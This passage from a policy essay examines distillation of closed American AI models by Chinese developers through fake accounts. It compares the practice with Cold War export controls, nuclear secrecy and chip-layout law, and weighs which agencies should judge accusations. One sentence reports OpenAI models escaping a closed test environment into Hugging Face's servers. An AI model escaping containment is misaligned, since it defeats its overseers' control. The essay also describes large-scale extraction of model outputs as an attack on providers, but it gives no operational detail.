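Snuffle is a much better comparison for open weights than for Claude's answers, because nobody can recall a published algorithm or published weights, whereas Anthropic can stop supplying answers. If Congress banned the publication of weights, a developer could cite *Bernstein*, though it might not help much. The court stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). One of the two judges in the majority relied on the fact that programmers use source code to communicate with one another. Programmers don't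 read model weights, a file of several hundred billion numbers, to learn each other's ideas.

### Nuclear secrets and *The Progressive*

The Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists. According to *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), the government does not have to show that anyone classified or leaked the information. The Act can therefore apply to a person who works out a design from public sources.

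In March 1979 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb by the journalist Howard Morland. Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, since that also takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. American officials make the same kind of argument about distillation when they say that the harm lies in the time saved.

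The magazine's lawyers replied that the information was already in the public domain. Other newspapers then published the supposed secret, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November, as Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

That delay probably achieved very little. The United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and by 1979 four other countries had tested their own. In AI, however, the whole American lead over Kimi K3 is about six months, so a control that fails after six months could still be worthwhile if it delays the people it is meant to delay.

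Besides secrecy, the difficulty of obtaining the material has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. A country that knows how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and factories that make either are expensive and hard to hide. Access to advanced chips is a similar but much weaker barrier in AI, because companies sell and rent them for ordinary business.

The nuclear comparison is a poor fit for most of what distillers collect. Weapons laboratories don't sell their designs to the public, whereas Anthropic sells its models' answers to millions of people, and nearly all of those answers concern ordinary tasks such as fixing spreadsheets and software bugs. Anthropic could not sell the product if every answer were classified as soon as a model produced it. The comparison is more reasonable for a working exploit or instructions for making a pathogen, because a single answer of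 that kind can be dangerous whether or not anyone trains a model on it.

### The chip law of 1984

A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon in layers, and the pattern of those layers is called a mask work. In the early 1980s a rival could photograph the layers of a successful chip and make a near-duplicate without paying to design it. American chip companies called this piracy. Copyright did not clearly cover such functional designs, so the companies asked Congress for help.

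The U.S. Senate considered a bill that would have added chip layouts, known as mask works, to copyright law. Congress instead passed a separate law, the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which covers only these layouts and protects them for ten years. This was a sensible way to limit the new right. Sokhansanj fears that a right in model outputs would spread to ordinary disputes between American companies, but this concern would be less serious if Congress drafted that right as narrowly.

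The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act allows reverse engineering. A competitor may copy a layout to study it and may use what it learns in its own chip, as long as the new layout is original. Courts look for records of the competitor's own work, but records alone are not enough. In *Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices* (1992), AMD pointed to a long and costly design effort. Brooktree answered that the records mostly documented AMD's failures, and that AMD had copied Brooktree's layout once it understood how the layout worked. The appeals court upheld the finding of infringement, as Revision Legal's *The SCPA* notes.

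If Congress applied the same approach to AI, running a stolen copy of Claude's weights would be piracy. Training a different model on Claude's answers would look more like reverse engineering, because the new model has its own weights and its developer has added data, computing power and engineering. Moonshot might well win a case over such training, unless the law separately punished its use of false accounts.

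Anthropic could reply that lawmakers have tolerated reverse engineering largely because it is slow and expensive, giving the original developer time to recover its investment. Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002) argue in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* that restrictions can be justified where copying becomes so cheap and fast that it destroys this head start. Whether distillation has reached that point depends on how many months it saves. Guan's royalty scheme is a compromise like the chip law, but with a shorter term.

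The chip law was unusually successful at getting other countries to cooperate. Congress generally protected foreign companies' layouts only if their governments protected American ones. Japan passed a comparable law in 1985, the European Community followed in 1986, and China issued rules in 2001. However, Goldberg (1993), in *Global Dimensions of Intellectual Property Rights in Science and Technology*, lists the difficulty of extending protection abroad among the law's shortcomings.

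The law's effect on piracy is hard to judge because companies have rarely sued under it. It may have deterred copying, but chips also soon became too complicated to duplicate from photographs. A distillation law could become outdated just as quickly, for example if developers came to rely mainly on open-weight models as teachers.

### Where distillation fits

The table compares the four cases with distillation from closed American models.

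| | Milling machines | Encryption | Bomb designs | Chip layouts | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone see the transfer? | Yes, but false papers hid it | Hardly ever | Only on publication | Yes, in the finished chip | The provider can see requests, but not always who sent them |
| How many suppliers? | Companies in several allied countries | Hundreds worldwide | A few governments | One owner per layout | A few American companies, plus resellers |
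| Is it an ordinary product? | Yes, for factories | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with millions of customers |
| Do allies agree? | On the principle, less on the details | Only partly | Largely | Yes, after reciprocal laws | Hardly tested |
| Does it spread once released? | Slowly, machine by machine | Almost at once | Yes, but a bomb needs rare materials | Yes, by copying the chip | Yes, through transcripts and open weights |

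CoCom is the closest precedent, mainly because distillers, like those who evaded its controls, rely on intermediaries and false declarations. American officials have some advantages over their Cold War predecessors. Anthropic can refuse a distiller's next request, whereas Japan could not switch off Toshiba's machines once they were in Leningrad. American companies also make the best closed models, so the US government does not yet need a committee of allies to restrict access to them.

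That advantage ends when a distiller publishes its model's weights, which are as hard to recall as published encryption code. Controls at the source can therefore delay the spread of an ability but cannot reverse it.

Export controls work only while customers lack a good substitute. In *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the National Academies warned that widespread unilateral controls were counterproductive once many countries had advanced technology. The panel made an exception for rare cases in which a control would be effective or might soon persuade other countries to join. Restricting access to a model with no foreign equal could qualify for a few months. Restricting one that Kimi or Qwen can already match would mostly repeat the mistake of the 1990s rules that limited exported browsers to 40-bit encryption when stronger encryption was available abroad.

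## Which bodies should govern it

Anthropic can see a distiller's requests, but it can do no more than close the accounts. The Commerce Department can cut a Chinese company off from American chips, but it relies largely on Anthropic and its rivals to identify who has been copying. No other candidate has both the evidence and the power to act on it. Giving one body both would create a different risk, because nobody else could check its accusations.

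### Evidence, power and speed

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Requests and account details on their own services | Nothing, though they can close accounts | Minutes to weeks |
| Commerce Department | Licence applications, company reports, shared intelligence | Export licences, and listings that cut off foreign buyers | Hours to years |
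| Security agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI) | Foreign intelligence and what companies report | Evidence, if the FBI gets a court order | Months, for public accusations |
| NIST and CAISI | Models they test and data that companies volunteer | Nothing | A week for a quick test, much longer for a standard |
| Congress | Whatever it subpoenas | New duties and penalties, if it passes a law | Months to years |
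| Courts | Evidence that each side must hand over | Damages or prison, within their reach | Often years |
| Allied governments | Resellers and data centres on their territory | Their own companies | Months to years |
| United States and China jointly | What each agrees to disclose | Chinese developers and resellers, if Beijing is willing | Unknown |

Speed matters because the American lead is only several months. Commerce's letter took Fable off the market within hours, but its listing of DeepSeek, which officials approved in 2025, was still on hold in June 2026. The administration claimed the legal power to act in both cases but was willing to use it only in Fable's.

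Technical bodies can also be quick. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it on 16 July. But they were testing what the model could do. They would have needed records from Anthropic and Moonshot to find out whether Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers, and CAISI cannot demand those records.

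### Whom each body answers to

| Body | Answers to | What it could gain | Likely cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Shareholders | Fewer cheap rivals | Honest customers lose access |
| Commerce Department | The President | Bargaining power in trade talks | Customers worldwide lose a product, as in June |
| Security agencies | The President and congressional committees | More access to models and data | The accused cannot correct evidence it never sees |
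| NIST and CAISI | The Commerce Secretary | A larger budget and role | Many companies adopt a weak defence |
| Congress | Voters | Credit for being tough on China | A bad definition stays in law for years |
| Courts | Higher courts | Very little | A bad ruling, which an appeal may correct |
| Allied governments | Their own voters | Access to both countries' models | Their companies lose one or the other |
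| United States and China jointly | Each country's leaders | Concessions on chips or minerals | One side relies on a promise it cannot verify |

The AI companies have the most obvious conflict of interest, since they benefit if the government punishes a rival they have accused. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that companies become gatekeepers when governments regulate who may use a model. They have to monitor customers and judge their intentions, although their commercial incentives may differ from the public interest.

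The Commerce Department has a less obvious conflict of interest. It contains both BIS, which would punish the copying, and CAISI, which could measure the harm it causes. The department also exists partly to promote American business.

CAISI has little protection from the rest of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported that a Senate bill would authorise its work on voluntary standards. Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* says a draft law from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would formally establish CAISI, but the Secretary would appoint its director. If CAISI found that distillation saves Chinese developers only a month, its director would have to tell a Secretary whose department might be preparing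 to punish those developers. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish the results would make it easier to report such a finding.

### What Washington has proposed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, and it is already in force. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

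One of the order's aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but it contains no specific measure against distillation. It does direct the Attorney General to prioritize the laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Prosecutors could use these laws against people who open false accounts, though the order is directed at people who use AI to break into computers.

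The order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but another clause preserves every department's existing powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce cited its existing powers to require a licence for Fable and Mythos.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September to make government testing compulsory (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release, so that it could assess whether the models would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer had argued that a voluntary system works only for companies that behave well (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*).

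Compulsory testing could help the government decide which American models most need protection from distillation. It would do less to control copies made by distillation, because Moonshot can publish a model from Beijing without the NSA's approval.

The proposal that most directly addresses the problem is the AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported in October that the bill would have NIST write voluntary standards for defending models against distillers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. NIST is well suited to this because, if it gets the definition wrong, it can revise a voluntary standard much more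 easily than Congress can amend a statute such as DAAMTA.

One provision would let NIST's director designate particular people or organisations as "entities of concern". Congress should give that job to another body, because NIST has no investigators of its own and would find it harder to get candid technical help from the industry if it also made accusations.

Harrigan told Johnson that China may be choosing to stay 6 to 12 months behind, at 5 to 10 per cent of the cost, until the American market falters and China can leap ahead. Kevin Xu, cited by Lambert in Interconnects, argues instead that if Chinese companies rely on distillation, they will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead, so cutting them off might help them in the long run. Both arguments are speculative, but Harrigan's requires Chinese developers to be able to take the lead at short notice, which implies that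 they are already doing a good deal of original research.

IAPS has proposed a similar project, an "AI Distillation Defense Framework" led by NIST, and also wants the government to consider using the Entity List and PAIP sanctions. In a later paper, IAPS asks the White House to state publicly which legal powers it intends to use. Even people who doubt the threat should support such a statement, because an accused company would know what it risked and what the government had to prove.

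#### Measuring the harm first

Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study the safety risk of distillation before the government takes stronger measures. Estimates of the American lead differ, which is a good reason to do the study first. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that the lead had once been 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped narrow it to 4 to 6 months, according to Just Security. Mowshowitz estimated the lead at about eight months in January 2025 and six in July 2026, a much smaller change. The accusing companies founded Meserole's forum, and Mowshowitz's figures are one commentator's rough judgements.

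CAISI could work with an open developer to run a small version of the experiment described earlier, in which copies of one model learn from different teachers. Waiting for the results before doing anything would be harmful if copying is bringing dangerous hacking skills forward by months. In the meantime, companies can close false accounts, prosecutors can pursue fraud and NIST can write voluntary standards. Those steps make sense whether copying saves one month or six, but blocking Moonshot's business with Americans is much harder to justify if copying saves only one.

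### Objections from those who would pay

Lambert's *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, is partly a warning about what regulation would do to open models. He writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Allen Institute's Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models.

He also describes a chain that would be hard to classify. A developer uses GPT to write examples for training a small model that turns PDFs into clean text, runs a large number of documents through that model, and trains a new model on the resulting text. Anyone applying a law against distillation would have to decide whether the new model was distilled from GPT, and a university group would probably have to pay a lawyer to guess the answer.

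Lambert does not expect Congress to ban open models outright, but he fears vague liability and paperwork that only large companies can handle. If Chinese open models disappeared from the American market, he thinks building widely used replacements would take at least six months, and by then many researchers would have moved to closed platforms. The Center for Data Innovation, which supports legislation, shares some of this concern. It warns against criminalising ordinary academic benchmarking and against a law that restricts American developers while foreign ones continue distilling.

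Lambert would call the conduct jailbreaking or abuse, and he wants the AI companies to explain why they find their APIs so hard to secure. The government could reasonably make that explanation a condition of its help.

#### Countries that depend on other people's models

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, describe the United States and China as the "producer states" of frontier AI and everyone else as dependent on them to some degree. The two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. When allied businesses and governments lost access to Anthropic's best models in June, their contracts gave them no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge, though they warn that this hedge is more politically exposed than people assume.

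Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should not follow if the United States tightens restrictions on Chinese AI. Banning Chinese open-weight models would do the most harm to British companies that cannot afford the largest American developers' fees. The paper cites an estimate from the investment firm a16z that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

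Allied governments therefore have mixed interests. If copying Claude makes Kimi better, a British start-up that uses Kimi benefits. Its government has little commercial reason to help Anthropic, but good reason to worry if the copied model makes hacking easier. Washington would probably get more help from allies if it asked them to act on dangerous abilities and fraudulent resellers rather than give up cheap models.

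Chatham House would go further and focus on what models can do, whoever built them. It cites an incident in July, when OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. Rules against Chinese copying would not have prevented it. Chatham House sees Britain's AI Security Institute as the kind of technical body governments need.

#### The view from Fudan

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) attributes the crackdown to commercial anxiety and politics. It argues that American companies want the state to protect their investment and that officials have turned a technical practice into a security issue. It cites Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, both trained on text from GPT models, as evidence of a double standard.

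Those examples are fair as far as the technique goes. A third is weaker because the American company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model from the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is not distillation. The article also mentions the accusation of fraudulent accounts without answering it.

Fudan's objection to one country defining "security red lines" for everyone else is more persuasive. People outside the United States have been asked to accept accusations they cannot check. But a body led by Beijing would have the same problem. Xi Jinping promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and Chatham House considers China's motives as competitive as America's.

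### When the accused company denies it

Suppose an American provider says that a developer in Beijing collected 20 million answers through 10,000 fake accounts. The developer replies that it learned from an open-weight model and had nothing to do with the accounts.

Under current rules, the End-User Review Committee could list the developer without hearing its side, and only the same committee, by unanimous vote, could remove it. American courts could do little, because the 2018 export-control Act exempts BIS from most ordinary judicial review. The developer would have to argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers.

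A fairer procedure would first separate three claims: that the accounts sent the requests, that the developer controlled the accounts, and that the developer trained on the answers.

The provider's logs can establish the first claim. The provider should do the detecting, since nobody else sees the traffic, but an outside examiner should check the result. The examiner would not need to read 20 million exchanges. If a random sample of n accounts shows that a share p of them fits the accusation, the usual margin of error is about

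1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 0.9 and n at 400, this is about 0.03, so checking 400 accounts would give an estimate within about three percentage points, whether the provider had accused 10,000 accounts or 100,000. The examiner should choose the sample and include some accounts that the provider had cleared, to test whether the provider's method distinguishes distillers from busy programmers.

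CAISI has the technical knowledge to organise this. But if BIS decides the punishment, the examiner should not report only to the Commerce Secretary. Congress could require the examiner to send its findings, without customers' private data, to the accused developer and to congressional committees at the same time.

The second claim, that the developer controlled the accounts, needs evidence from payment records, network traces and perhaps intelligence, which the FBI and NSA are best placed to assess. They should state how much of their conclusion rests on the provider's evidence, since otherwise one company's claim can look like two independent findings. If NIST published a common standard for this kind of attribution, everyone could grade the evidence the same way.

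Only the developer's records are likely to settle the third claim. Testing the finished model will seldom be enough, because it could have learned the same things from strong open-weight models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, calls this "teacher ambiguity". The developer could let an examiner sworn to confidentiality search its training data for the disputed answers. It might refuse because it was guilty, because it feared exposing its methods, or because Beijing forbade it. An agreement between the two governments would help, since Beijing can order a Chinese developer to open its records and Washington cannot.

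#### Who decides, and who can appeal

The US International Trade Commission, an independent agency, already handles some similar disputes. It investigates claims that imported goods rely on stolen trade secrets, including secrets taken abroad. Each side's outside lawyers can see the other side's confidential documents under a protective order, and the loser can appeal to a federal court. Foreign companies take part because they could lose access to the American market.

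The Commission could not simply take over distillation cases. It can block imported articles, but a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that digital files sent electronically are not articles. Its investigations also usually take more than a year. Congress would have to extend the Commission's powers and shorten its timetable, or require BIS to adopt similar procedures.

BIS's committee could still decide on a listing, provided it had to read the examiner's report, hear the developer and give written reasons. A court should then be able to review the decision, looking at classified evidence in private where necessary. Such review helped Xiaomi, which Anthropic has since accused of distillation. In January 2021 the Defense Department labelled Xiaomi a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued, and in March a federal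 judge halted the designation after finding the evidence inadequate. The department agreed to withdraw it in May. Xiaomi could bring an ordinary challenge because the department had acted under a different law from the one that shields BIS from such challenges.

Others would also need a way to appeal. An American start-up that runs on the accused developer's model should be able to comment before a sanction cuts it off. An honest customer whose account is among the 10,000 should be able to have a person review the closure.

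The July antitrust bill would give some protection to a customer that several providers shut out together. According to the Office of Sen. Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), boycotts would remain illegal, and companies would bear the burden of proof and be liable for acting in bad faith.

The provider can close the suspect accounts on the day it finds them, without waiting for any of this. A listing can wait a few weeks for the examiner, because it would not recover the answers the developer had already collected.
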